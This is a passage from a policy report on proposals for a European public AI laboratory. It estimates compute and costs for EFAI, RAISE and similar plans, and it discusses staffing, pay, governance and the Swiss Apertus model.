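A third version would bring countries together to work on safety. Ho and colleagues described such an "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The project would give leading researchers computing time and access to the companies' models, but they warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them most.

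The most radical proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis put forward in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would have to enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium might not need to outspend today's companies, because it would have no rivals to keep up with.

The table compares the four. Apart from the think tank's budget, the costs are rough estimates. Some of the rules are inferred from each laboratory's purpose because its advocates have not written them down.

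| Version | Members | Control | Publication | Security | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-science centre | European states | A council of states, with scientists choosing the research | Everything by default | Similar to a university's | About €1.3 billion a year, if it matched CERN |
| European competitor | EU and EEA states, and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada | Member countries, with advice from two expert boards | Case by case | In tiers, strictest for model weights | €30–35 billion over three years |
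| Joint safety project | As many AI powers as will join | Member governments, though companies could refuse access to their models | Safety methods, but not working attacks | High, because staff handle unreleased models | Perhaps a few hundred million euros a year |
| Exclusive developer | Enough states to enforce a ban | Member states jointly | Very little about how to build the models | The highest | Up to the members, plus the cost of enforcement |

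A government that says it supports a CERN for AI should specify which row of the table it means. The first could start with a modest budget and friendly neighbours, while the last would need the United States and China to give up their own frontier programmes.

### The €30 billion plan

Juijn and colleagues published the think tank's first plan in 2024. It asks for €30–35 billion over three years, mainly for computing, and proposes one site for the researchers and between one and five for the chips. Reddel and Pataki later estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that the laboratory would probably need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

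Each superchip contains two AI chips, which is easy to miss. The order is therefore for 400,000 chips, and at Epoch AI's rate of 2.53 H100e each that makes

N = 200,000 × 2 × 2.53 ≈ 1.01 million H100e

Someone who counted each superchip as one chip would get half that number.

Whether the budget covers the order depends on the price. *Building CERN for AI*, a later blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations, states that €400 million would buy and connect about 5,000 GB200s. If these are superchips, they cost €80,000 each, and 200,000 of them cost €16 billion. Electricity would add roughly €2.6 billion over three years at €0.12 per kilowatt-hour. That would leave €11–16 billion for buildings, staff and everything else, which looks workable. At the price xAI paid for Colossus, again treating a euro as a dollar, the same capacity would cost about €35 billion. The laboratory could not open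 at that price, because the entire budget would be gone before it paid for electricity, buildings or staff.

The plan was large enough for its time. Its €10–12 billion a year was at least twice what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024, and its million H100e was more than two and a half times OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year. If the chips were running today, the laboratory would be near the frontier. It could finish a run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 57 days if all its campuses worked as one machine, or in about nine and a half months on one of its five campuses.

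But nobody ordered the chips, and the same budget now looks small. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026 alone, four to five times the plan's yearly budget.

The gap would be wider by the time a new laboratory opened. Suppose governments approved the plan in 2027 and had the machines running at the end of 2029. To be one year behind the leader, the laboratory would have to match the leader's research fleet at the end of 2028. If OpenAI has 6 million H100e now, doubles its fleet each year and keeps half of it for research, that research fleet would be 12 million H100e. Chips will be cheaper by then, but even at €10,000 per H100e, €30 billion would buy only 3 million. Anyone using the 2024 figure in a 2027 budget proposal would need to recalculate it first.

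The think tank has since made its goal less ambitious, but has not lowered the price. Its blueprint says the institution should be able to work on the world's most advanced systems "one day", even if it does not start there. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that the richest developer will not always win. That is fair, but Chinese developers have access to far more chips than any European public programme, and the newer training methods that the blueprint presents as an opportunity for newcomers also need many chips.

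The blueprint divides the institution into two halves that would compete for chips. One half would work like ARPA, the American defence research agency whose programme directors pay outside teams to pursue ambitious goals. The other half would be in-house teams, which would combine the results and handle sensitive work. Funding outside teams should bring in ideas from universities that a closed laboratory would miss. But the chips lent to those teams would be unavailable for the laboratory's own main model. Unless the founding rules reserve a share for large runs, the laboratory could gradually turn back into a shared computing pool.

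### What Europe has founded so far

The Commission's answer to the CERN idea is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* puts the pilot's funding at €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research* describes a virtual institute that will grow gradually until 2034 and concentrate on scientific and socially useful AI. RAISE may help chemists and climate scientists a good deal. But without a site or a shared machine, it lacks most of what made CERN work, and Hoos and Irgens's warning about repackaging seems to apply to it.

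The Commission has also paid for a single large model. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition with one winner. According to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*, the winning consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model for all 24 official EU languages.

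The Frontier AI Grand Challenge offers much less computing capacity than its name suggests. FCT's *Comissão Europeia lança Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, a notice from Portugal's science funding agency, says that the winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year and must build a model with at least 400 billion parameters (weights). JUPITER and the older EuroHPC machines together have roughly 40,000 H100e, so 2.5% is about 1,000. Over a year, that provides about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for today's largest training runs. The agency is therefore wrong by a wide margin when it describes the conditions as comparable to those behind the world's most advanced models. The consortium can still reach 400 billion parameters if its model uses only a fraction of them for each token, as the rules encourage, but a parameter count doesn't show how much training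 a model has had.

The closest thing to a CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing capacity with private investment in a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, gives the computing time as 100 million GPU-hours a year.

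If those are H100-class chips, the laboratory will have the equivalent of

100,000,000 / 8,760 ≈ 11,400 H100e

running all year. That is about twice Isambard-AI, half of JUPITER and 1.3% of what OpenAI used for research and training at the end of 2025. A run of 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP would take nearly 14 years.

The private money is €160 million a year, which would cover little more than a day of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget. If the laboratory spent half of it on staff, at €400,000 each including overheads, it could employ 200 people. The other half would rent about 4,600 more H100e. The laboratory would be a serious research institute, perhaps the best funded of its kind in Europe, but still much smaller than a frontier laboratory.

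Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion. It is unclear whether this includes the computing time, which at €2 an hour would be worth €200 million a year. Even the €800 million has only been committed, not paid. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges but, by its own account, received only about $130 million in donations. It then set up a for-profit arm to pay for computing. The seven governments should publish each partner's payment schedule and what happens if one stops paying.

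EFAI is probably the European Frontier AI Initiative under a new name, since it has the same initials, non-profit form and main backers. If so, it launched eight months late. In January, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that France, Germany and the Commission planned a launch in late March. Three weeks later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the funding, location and leadership were still undecided. Telecompaper expects work to start in the second quarter of 2027.

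Much less is known about its staff. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) names one member of an advisory committee, Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS. Thirty researchers backed the earlier plan, but no adviser or supporter has agreed to move there to work. A laboratory that opens by next June needs a director now, because good researchers will want to know who they would work for.

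The table sets these projects beside the think tank's plan.

| Project | Committed or proposed | H100e running all year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | About 6,100 for one year, if all the money rented chips | Running as a virtual institute |
| Frontier AI Grand Challenge | Up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year | About 1,000 | Winner chosen |
| EFAI | €800 million of private money over five years, and 100 million GPU-hours a year | 11,400, plus any it rents | Launched, due to start work in spring 2027 |
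| Centre for Future Generations plan | €30–35 billion over three years | About 1 million | Proposal |

EFAI's founders seem to be relying more on new ideas than on scale. Le Fil IA reports that the laboratory will study new designs such as world models, which learn how physical surroundings change and how an action would affect them. This is a sensible use of 11,400 H100e, since Google researchers needed only eight chips and three and a half days in 2017 to train the first large transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. But Google published the design, and OpenAI was among those that gained most from it. If EFAI finds something equally good and publishes it, companies with a hundred times its computing power will probably build the first large version, and the discovery could advance science without making Europe any more independent.

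Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, coordinates a coalition called Next Frontier AI, which instead wants to use public money to start three new frontier laboratories led by researchers, beginning with a competition in July 2026. Three teams can test different ideas, and a failed laboratory costs less than a failed national institute. But the public would have far less say over what these companies build, and an American firm could buy the one that succeeds unless the grant agreement prevents it.

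### An instrument that ages quickly

The comparison with CERN is weakest on equipment. AI chips can be rented by the hour, whereas a particle collider cannot be rented or split among seven countries, and no company wants to build one. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, switched it on in 2008 and expects to use it until about 2041. A leading AI computer falls far behind within a few years, so steady member contributions would work for AI only if a large part of them paid for new chips every year.

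The better reply is that the shared instrument could be a model instead of a machine. A large training run is expensive and cannot usefully be split into 200 small ones, but hundreds of groups can study the finished model cheaply. A public laboratory could release the weights together with the training data and the intermediate versions saved during training, which companies rarely do. Researchers could then trace when a dangerous ability appeared and which data caused it. This is a good argument for the open-science version, and it holds even if the model is not at the frontier, though a model that is too small may lack the abilities most worth studying.

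### Secrets and dividends

CERN can publish everything because its discoveries, such as the Higgs boson, have no direct commercial or military use. But a model that finds software vulnerabilities is useful to both a bank and an intelligence agency. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that a CERN for AI could not be as open, and proposes tiers of security, with open work at one level and closely guarded research at another. That is reasonable, but the members would have to agree on who gets into the most secure tier. Governments that keep secrets from one another would want to vet each other's citizens, and the largest contributors would probably ask for earlier access.

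Reddel and Pataki also propose a shareholder system, in which member countries and companies receive dividends from commercial models. This would give finance ministries a reason to join, but also a reason to keep the best models closed, because models that anyone can download earn little. The founders should agree on what to publish before the laboratory produces its first valuable result. One workable rule would be to publish safety research and anything more than a year old by default, and to require a recorded vote for each exception.

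EFAI has a milder form of the problem. Bertuzzi described it as aiming to fill the gap before commercial research and to help staff start companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* summarises the seven-country project as a way to foster European start-ups. If private partners pay the salaries while the public supplies the chips, those partners could shape the research by threatening to leave. Researchers who plan to found a company also have an incentive to hold back their best idea until they leave.

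### Sites, treaties and delay

Member states that pay for a laboratory usually want some of the money spent in their own countries. CERN has one main site, near Geneva, and keeps its members content partly through purchasing rules that can let suppliers from countries with few contracts match the lowest bid. At ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, members mostly contribute parts instead of cash, which gives work to their own industries but makes the machine harder to assemble. They signed the agreement in 2006 and hoped to start around 2016, but the current plan is to begin research in 2034.

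As a compromise, the think tank proposes housing the staff at one site and the chips at up to five. EFAI may have less choice. If its 100 million GPU-hours come in equal shares from existing machines in seven countries, each country supplies about 1,600 H100e, and the largest single run can use only that many. Fewer hours on one machine would be more useful to the laboratory. The founders could arrange this by letting some countries pay others to provide their share.

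A treaty would also take too long. CERN's treaty came into force nearly five years after the first official proposal in December 1949. A private fleet that only doubles each year grows more than 25-fold in that time. The Centre for Future Generations therefore recommends a joint undertaking, the legal form EuroHPC already has. The EU can create one by regulation, without needing every national parliament to ratify a treaty. Britain and Canada would still have to negotiate their own terms, and the money would still come from budgets that governments argue over for years.

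EFAI was late even though it avoided a treaty. Euronews' *Raport wysłannika UE* (2026) reported on 30 November that an EU envoy gives Europe 12 to 18 months to stay in the AI race with the United States and China. Such deadlines are partly rhetoric, but if this one is taken literally, up to half of the time will have passed when EFAI opens. The quickest remedy is to rent chips for a small founding team at once and negotiate the permanent site while the team works.

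### Whether a public laboratory would add to the race

A new frontier developer, even a public one, could give the others a reason to hurry. Companies that expect a rival to overtake them may spend less time on testing, and a laboratory that publishes its methods could speed all of them up. Reddel and Pataki reply that their proposed laboratory would serve society instead of shareholders and so escape the worst of this competition. Yet in the same article they promise Europe a market share worth trillions of euros and call the project perhaps its last chance to catch up. A director hired on those terms would face the same pressure as a company's chief executive. President Macron said of Europe's position that "we want to win this race" when he closed the conference at which EFAI began.

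A public laboratory's effect on the race depends on its size. With 11,400 H100e, EFAI is too small to alarm the leading developers and would influence the race mainly through what it publishes. A laboratory with a million H100e or more could plausibly make them move faster. Its members could reduce that risk by committing in advance to delay any release that fails an independent test, and to pause large runs if the other leading developers agree to do the same. Private companies find such promises hard to keep when investors want growth, but a public laboratory might keep them as long as its budget did not depend on beating a competitor.

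The joint safety project largely avoids this problem because it would not build the most capable models. But it would depend on companies for access to them. The leading developers might well share older models and withhold the ones whose abilities governments most need to understand.

### The danger of a public monopoly

The exclusive developer would end the race by eliminating competitors, but this would also remove every check that comes from having more than one developer. Today a researcher who thinks a company is hiding something can move to a rival, and outsiders can compare one company's claims with another's models. With a single developer, the problem of withheld models would become general, because nobody else would have a similar model for comparison. A faction that took control of the institution, or a member state that seized its machines, would hold a technology that everyone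 else had promised not to build.

Supporters can reply that several governments watching one another are safer than a few company boards, and that a race without rules could end worse. The first point depends heavily on the voting rules. If every decision needs only a majority, a large bloc can direct the laboratory against the rest. One safer rule would let any two or three members halt a training run but require a large majority to resume it or release the model. Members could also keep the chips in several countries, so that no single government could run the whole system. These rules would slow the laboratory down, so they would be practical only if it had no competitors.

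The European competitor would be one developer among many, so it carries less of this risk, but its accountability is incomplete. In the think tank's blueprint, a board of member representatives protects the mission, two expert boards give advice, and the member countries keep final control. This works well for setting priorities, but it leaves the power to stop a dangerous run with the governments that paid for it and want results from it. A court or regulator outside the institution should also have that power.

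### Inspecting laboratories instead of founding one

Some people who worry about dangerous AI would rather copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The IAEA monitors nuclear material rather than building reactors for its members. Under safeguards agreements, states declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the declarations by measuring the material, sealing containers and reviewing camera footage. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

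An AI version of the IAEA would track chips. Developers would declare their large data centres and any training run above an agreed size, and inspectors would compare the declarations with power use, chip sales and records from the machines. It would be cheap compared with the European competitor, since the IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about a twenty-fifth of what the competitor would cost. It would also cover private laboratories, which a rival laboratory has no power to inspect.

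Chips are harder to inspect than uranium, however. A data centre can switch within a day from training a dangerous model to answering customers' questions, and someone can copy a finished model onto a few disks. Even with uranium, inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq until after the 1991 Gulf War. The politics are also harder. The treaty behind most IAEA inspections lets five nuclear powers keep their weapons and does not require them to accept the same checks as other members. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China would miss nearly all the frontier laboratories.

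An inspectorate also needs staff who have trained large models and so can recognise suspicious records. A modest public laboratory such as EFAI could give them that experience on its own machines, years before the large powers agree to admit inspectors.

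## Recruiting and keeping the staff

A government that orders chips today can have them running within about two years. It may need longer to find people who can use all of them at once, because most of those people work for the companies the programme is meant to counterbalance.

Public programmes draw on five kinds of specialist. Facility operators look after power, cooling and hardware, and training engineers keep thousands of chips working on a single job. Research leads choose the model's size and data and judge which results from small experiments will hold in a large run. Evaluators test finished models, and security staff protect the weights and the users' data.

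| Programme | Staff it must employ | Staff it can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of borrowed machines | User-support engineers and people to run the allocations | Facility operators and research leads |
| Bought computing time | Contract managers, and engineers who can check what the operator delivers | Facility operators and most security staff |
| State-owned machines | Facility operators, support engineers and security staff | Research leads |
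| Testing institute | Evaluators and security staff | Facility operators and training engineers |
| Public laboratory | Training engineers, research leads, evaluators and security staff | Facility operators, if it rents its chips |

### Why experience of large runs is scarce

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models shows what training engineers deal with. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults stopped the job 419 times, or about once every 3.1 hours. If other chips fail at the same rate, the average time between stops on N chips is

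T = 3.1 hours × 16,384 / N

A job on all 5,448 of Isambard-AI's chips would stop about every nine hours, and a job on 100,000 chips about every half hour. If finding the fault and restarting from the last saved copy takes ten minutes, Isambard-AI would lose less than 2% of its time and the larger machine about a quarter. Engineers on the larger machine therefore have to automate repairs that a smaller team can do by hand, and they can rarely practise this anywhere else.

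Research leads learn by comparing the results of large training runs with predictions from their small experiments. At current scale a run can cost $1 billion or more, so few people get many attempts, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. Testing models does not provide this experience. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute do not receive information about how developers train the leading models.

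An organisation can also train its own experts. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that he filled core posts mainly with recent graduates and people a few years into their careers. But DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, had already bought thousands of chips that they could learn on. A public programme that divides its machine among 200 projects will not produce experts this way, however good the applicants are.

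### Where the specialists work

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004, and that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, 71% of people who earned AI doctorates at American and Canadian universities in 2022 went into industry and 20% into academia. The Index also found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and more than 90% in 2025. The share of new doctorate holders going into industry barely changed between 2020 and 2022, but those figures are too old to show the effect of the pay rises since then.

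OpenAI had about 4,000 employees at the end of 2025, though many of them sell or support products. Meta credited more than 500 people in its Llama 3 report, so a few hundred specialists is a realistic minimum for making a large general model in the usual way.

Public centres operate with fewer staff, partly by borrowing people from universities. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained the Apertus model on up to 4,096 chips of the H100's generation and released it in September 2025. Its technical report lists about a hundred people, many of them doctoral students and academics with other duties. The project added little to the universities' wage bills and gave young researchers experience of a fairly large training run. But doctoral students finish after four or five years, and a frontier laboratory is then an obvious employer.

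### How far public pay falls short

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, on top of salaries. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000. The EU's AI Office recruited technology specialists in 2024 as contract agents. Contract agents earn very roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year before allowances, but they pay a lower EU tax instead of national income tax.

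Britain has gone further than most governments in raising pay for AI specialists. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, an advert for researchers who attack models' safeguards, gives the whole technical scale as of September 2026:

| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,700 |
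| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,600 |

A "technical allowance" makes up the difference between base and total salary. *Delivery Manager*, the AI Security Institute's advert for an ordinary Grade 7 civil service post, offers £54,415 to £64,995. The Level 5 base salary falls within that range, so the institute can use the allowance to pay a specialist far more without changing the civil service scale. However, the allowance does not count towards the pension, so the generous 28.97% contribution rate applies only to the base salary.

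The top salary of £145,000 is about $195,000, or 13% of OpenAI's average share award alone. Salaries may stop there because British departments long needed Treasury approval to pay anyone £150,000 or more. The AI Security Institute's leaders do not earn much more than its best-paid specialists. *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, offered £100,000 to £162,500 for one of the institute's two top posts.

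### How Britain hired from the laboratories

British law normally requires departments to fill civil service posts through fair and open competition. AI specialists are used to a much faster process, often starting a job a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt appointments from the rule when the service's needs justify it.

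The institute approached the commission in 2024, and together they tried out "Class Approvals". The commission approves a type of post and the conditions for filling it, and the institute can then hire several people on those terms. The conditions include technical and behavioural interviews and regular reports. The commission also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. It later let the institute's department, DSIT, make more exceptions, and has since offered the method to other organisations. This account comes from the commission, which runs the scheme, but the safeguards are sensible and another country could copy them.

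Many of these posts are temporary. Departments may themselves approve appointments by exception for up to two years for posts below a senior grade (Civil Service Commission, 2024). DSIT's *Response* (2024) says that many of the department's recent exceptions were short-term technical hires for the institute. The time limit has also affected important posts, including a head of testing appointed for 24 months (Civil Service Commission, 2025).

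A two-year term wastes a lot of expertise. If a newcomer takes six months to become fully useful, the institute loses a quarter of the term, compared with a tenth of a five-year one. A public laboratory would lose more, because planning, experiments and a final training run could easily fill two years. Its research leads might then leave before applying what they had learned to a second model.

Security vetting makes short terms even harder to manage. The AI Security Institute can sponsor visas and hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. But its *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* says that the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A foreign recruit on a two-year appointment might leave just as she became eligible for the lower levels. A programme that needs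 secret work should therefore give foreign staff longer contracts from the start.

### Size and turnover

DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff by March 2026, but estimates of its total size vary. *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a March 2026 job advert that uses the institute's former name, the AI Safety Institute, gives about 250 staff, while the June advert for a director gives about 200. The institute may have shrunk, or the adverts may count seconded staff differently. The New York Times reported roughly 100 employees in May, which probably refers to the technical staff.

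Even the lower figures are impressive for a body founded in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical talent into government for less than private companies pay. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, enough to employ about 40 people at the top of the federal pay scale if it spent everything on staff. Its director resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

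The British institute has not published a turnover rate, but its leadership changed a great deal in 2026. An interim director led it in May, and in June it advertised for a director and a chief research officer to lead it jointly. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell had signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as its directors. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, left during the year, and the institute's careers page also lists a former research director.

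Some of these changes are promotions, and Irving gave family reasons for moving back to California. But management is clearly worried about retention. When AISI advertised in July for someone to lead its work on pay, at a salary of £44,620, it described pay, reward and retention as top priorities for its director and chief technical officer.

The institute also loses people to other public-interest organisations. Researchers from its alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, helped to found a non-profit called Resolution. Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The grant is almost twice the institute's yearly budget of £66 million, though it may cover several years. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit norms, but has said it will not match the shares that frontier laboratories offer.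 Its research may still benefit everyone, but the government can no longer decide what the researchers who left work on.

### The payroll for 500 specialists

Suppose a public laboratory employs 500 specialists at an average of £110,000, the middle of the British institute's Level 5. Employers also pay the pension contribution and a payroll tax of 15% on salary above £5,000:

£110,000 + £17,900 + £15,750 ≈ £143,700, or about $193,000 a person

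The table compares this with two higher rates of pay. The first, $500,000, is an assumed cost per person for a salary close to a private laboratory's, without shares. The second, $2 million, adds an amount similar to OpenAI's average share award. The machine costs assume that the laboratory rents its chips all year at $1.95 per H100e-hour.

| Pay | Cost of 500 people a year | Compared with 470,000 H100e ($8 billion a year) | Compared with 11,400 H100e ($195 million a year) |
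|---|---|---|---|
| British institute's scale | $97 million | 1.2% | 50% |
| Laboratory salary without shares | $250 million | 3.1% | 128% |
| Laboratory salary with shares | $1 billion | 12.5% | 513% |

The larger fleet is the minimum for a laboratory one year behind the frontier, and saving on salaries makes no sense at that scale. Raising the pay of all 500 staff from the British pay scale to $500,000 each would cost an extra $153 million a year, about one week's rent for the chips. If better engineers raised utilisation from 38% to 40%, the laboratory would get about 5% more useful computing, worth about $400 million a year.

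EFAI's fleet is the same size as the smaller fleet, so paying 500 people laboratory salaries would cost more than the machines. A staff of 100 to 200 would suit EFAI better but would leave few posts for training engineers.

A government that could afford a near-frontier machine could therefore afford competitive cash salaries. The difficulty is political, because ministers would have to defend hundreds of posts paying $500,000, more than twice the British prime minister's salary. The institute's budget shows that money is not always the main constraint. If its 100 to 120 technical staff earn £110,000 on average, they cost £14 million to £17 million a year, about a quarter of its funding. The institute could raise their pay by half for about £7 million more if the rules allowed it.

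European institutions have similar problems. The Centre for Future Generations wants a CERN for AI to offer competitive pay and avoid the hiring restrictions that have "plagued other European institutions". It also wants internationally known founders who can attract other staff. Seeking such founders seems right, because researchers choosing between jobs will probably care more about who leads a project than about its legal form.

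### What persuades people to come

The mission attracts some people. The New York Times reported that many of the British institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". But the phrase suggests that they expect to leave, and interviews with people who accepted public pay leave out those who refused it.

Conflict-of-interest rules can cost recruits more than the lower salary does. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, sold his shares in Anthropic after he joined. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the company's valuation, about $4 billion at the start of 2023, could soon reach $900 billion, which would be a 225-fold increase before dilution from new shares. Few specialists with large holdings will give up such a gain. A government could let them place their shares in a trust they do not control, but evaluators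 would still know which company's success would make them rich. The rule should therefore stay strict for people who test that company's models.

Irving's essay *Reflections on AISI* is useful evidence about research freedom because he had worked at DeepMind and changed his mind about what research he could do in government. When he joined, he expected to give up most technical safety research, since he thought it needed a developer's models and scale, but he later called this "a bad take". He argues that companies remain the easiest place for research that needs full access to a frontier model's internals or training at full scale, but that their safety teams explore a narrow range of ideas. He also found that government friction fell as the institute produced results.

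The institute promises recruits opportunities to publish, early access to several frontier models and "ample compute". The chance to publish is only a partial advantage, because the institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Early access is a stronger attraction for evaluators, who would otherwise have to join one developer and see mainly that developer's models.

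This evidence comes from people who test models or study safety. Engineers who train models want large machines to work on, and a public body with a few thousand chips can't provide them, whatever salary it pays. Compute is probably the best tool a government has for recruiting these engineers, which is another reason to give a new laboratory one large machine.

### Fewer people, or better-equipped rivals

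AI that can do research may reduce the number of people a public laboratory needs. If AI does a fraction a of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, a team of n people produces as much as

n / (1 − a)

people working without it. With a at 80%, 100 researchers do the work of 500. This is too generous, because people must check the results and experiments still take time on the chips. But it shows why a small difference in AI ability could matter a lot. A private laboratory whose system does 90% of the work would get the output of 1,000 people from the same 100.

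Even if a public laboratory hired equally good people, it might have to work with tools several months older than a private laboratory's, because developers can withhold their strongest systems. Kapoor and colleagues found in their first tests that AI agents were weak at open-ended research. While that remains true, having older tools will matter less for that kind of work.

Resolution is relying heavily on automated research, but not on large training runs. Its founders argue that theory makes automated research more reliable because a proof can show which machine-generated ideas are worth pursuing. This could work well for a small public team that has mathematicians but little compute. It helps much less with building a general model, because researchers usually have to train a system to find out whether an idea works. If automation produces many more ideas to test, the team will be short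 of compute instead of people.

Automation may also make it harder to train new specialists. Junior engineers learn by fixing failed computing jobs and running routine experiments, which are among the first tasks a laboratory would give to AI. A public laboratory could keep some of this work for trainees even when AI would do it faster. It should also ask developers for permission to use models they have withheld from release in its own research, because early access for testing does not necessarily include that right.

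## What public machines have produced so far

Researchers have trained complete language models on public machines in several European countries. All were well behind the best private models when they came out. Public bodies have had more success adapting and testing models that companies had already built, which takes far fewer chips.

### Apertus, Switzerland's open model

The most ambitious publicly trained model is Apertus, released in September 2025. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national computing centre, CSCS, trained it on Alps, a CSCS machine with 10,752 GH200 chips, about twice as many as Isambard-AI has. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the model, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Training the larger one took several months on 2,048 to 4,096 chips, or up to 38% of the machine.

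The usual rule for training compute gives

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The team's own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. That is about a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released two and a half years earlier, and about one three-hundredth of the estimate for today's largest runs.

The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, not counting failures and downtime. The team thinks it could now repeat the run in about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours including those overheads. At $1.95 an hour, the two totals imply a cost between $12 million and $17 million. Britain's entire open access call offered up to 8 million hours, and a run of this size would use more than two years of all the time the American NAIRR pool grants.

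These figures imply that the chips reached about 31% of their peak 16-bit speed while training, and about 21% over the full 90 days. Assuming 40% for a public team's first large run is probably too optimistic.

The engineers lost time to faults that smaller jobs rarely expose. A bug in Nvidia's driver slowed the machine unpredictably, a flaw in the Linux kernel crashed whole servers, and the storage system could not keep up until the team moved its data to faster disks. The team planned for a failure every few hours, whereas Meta's reported fault rate for Llama 3 would suggest about one every 12 hours on 4,096 chips. By the end, the job ran 80% as efficiently on 4,096 chips as on 32.

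The team published these problems and its fixes, which a private laboratory would have little reason to do. Isambard-AI uses the same chips and the same kind of network, so the engineers in Bristol can reuse much of the work.

### What the rules on data cost

The Swiss team used only openly available text and removed material whose owners had opted out. Websites opt out through a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated programs may copy. If a site had blocked AI programs by January 2025, the team also deleted its pages from copies made in earlier years. About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English, and the collection covers 1,811 languages.

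The team used the Goldfish objective to stop the model from reproducing its sources. This method leaves some of the tokens in each passage out of the error measurement during training, so the model is never trained to predict every token in a passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this prevented word-for-word recall even of texts that appeared 128 times in the training data.

They released the weights, the training code, the scripts that rebuild the data and the intermediate versions saved during training, which is far more than most developers of open-weight models publish.

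Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that Apertus did well on multilingual tests, but its largest version is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus in its products, told her that the model was about two years behind the best American ones at launch. This is one firm's estimate, but the firm likes the model and has no obvious reason to understate its performance.

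A shortage of chips for the final training run explains little of this lag. Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in April 2024, has the same number of weights as Apertus and was trained on about the same number of tokens, so it needed about the same amount of computation. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than Apertus. Yet it scored 146.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's o3, then less than eight months old, scored 147.3.

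DeepSeek got more from its computation partly because its model uses only a small share of its weights for each token, while Apertus uses all of them. The company also had years of its own experiments to build on and put much more effort into post-training.

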